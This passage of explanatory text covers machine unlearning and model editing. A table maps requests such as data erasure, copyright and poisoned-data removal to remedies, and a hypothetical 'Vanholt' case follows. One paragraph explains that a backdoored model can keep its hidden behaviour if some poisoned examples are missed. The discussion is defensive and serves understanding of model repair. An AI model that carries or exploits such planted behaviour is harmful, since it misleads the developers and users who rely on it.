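| Request | Best technical match | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a false statement about a person | Editing, with corrected documents for the next model | Related answers may not change |
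| Erase a person's data | Strict unlearning, plus suppression of what the model can still infer | The data may appear in documents nobody has found |
| Stop a model from reproducing a copyrighted text | Output filter or suppression | The text's influence remains |
| Remove the effect of training on a copyrighted text | Strict unlearning | No retrained model to compare with |
| Remove poisoned data | Attribution to find the examples, then strict unlearning | Missed examples may keep the attack working |
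| Limit hazardous knowledge | Filtering before training, plus suppression | Users can supply the knowledge in a prompt |

Repairing a model trained on poisoned data takes both influence functions and unlearning. Influence scores may help the developer find suspicious examples, but strict unlearning removes only the effect of the examples found. If an attacker inserted 100 examples and the developer finds 60, a model retrained without those 60 could still have the hidden behaviour. The better standard here is whether the behaviour is gone, even if the resulting model no longer matches the retrained one.

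In the Vanholt case, the developer should calculate the influence scores first, while the documents still exist and the model has not changed. It should then do the unlearning, followed by the edit to "Graz", and can delete the twelve documents once the tests are complete. If Vanholt later asks for the erasure of everything about her, the developer would also have to find the edit in its records and reverse it. "Graz" is personal data too, but it came from no training document, so retraining without her documents would not show how to remove it from the edited model.
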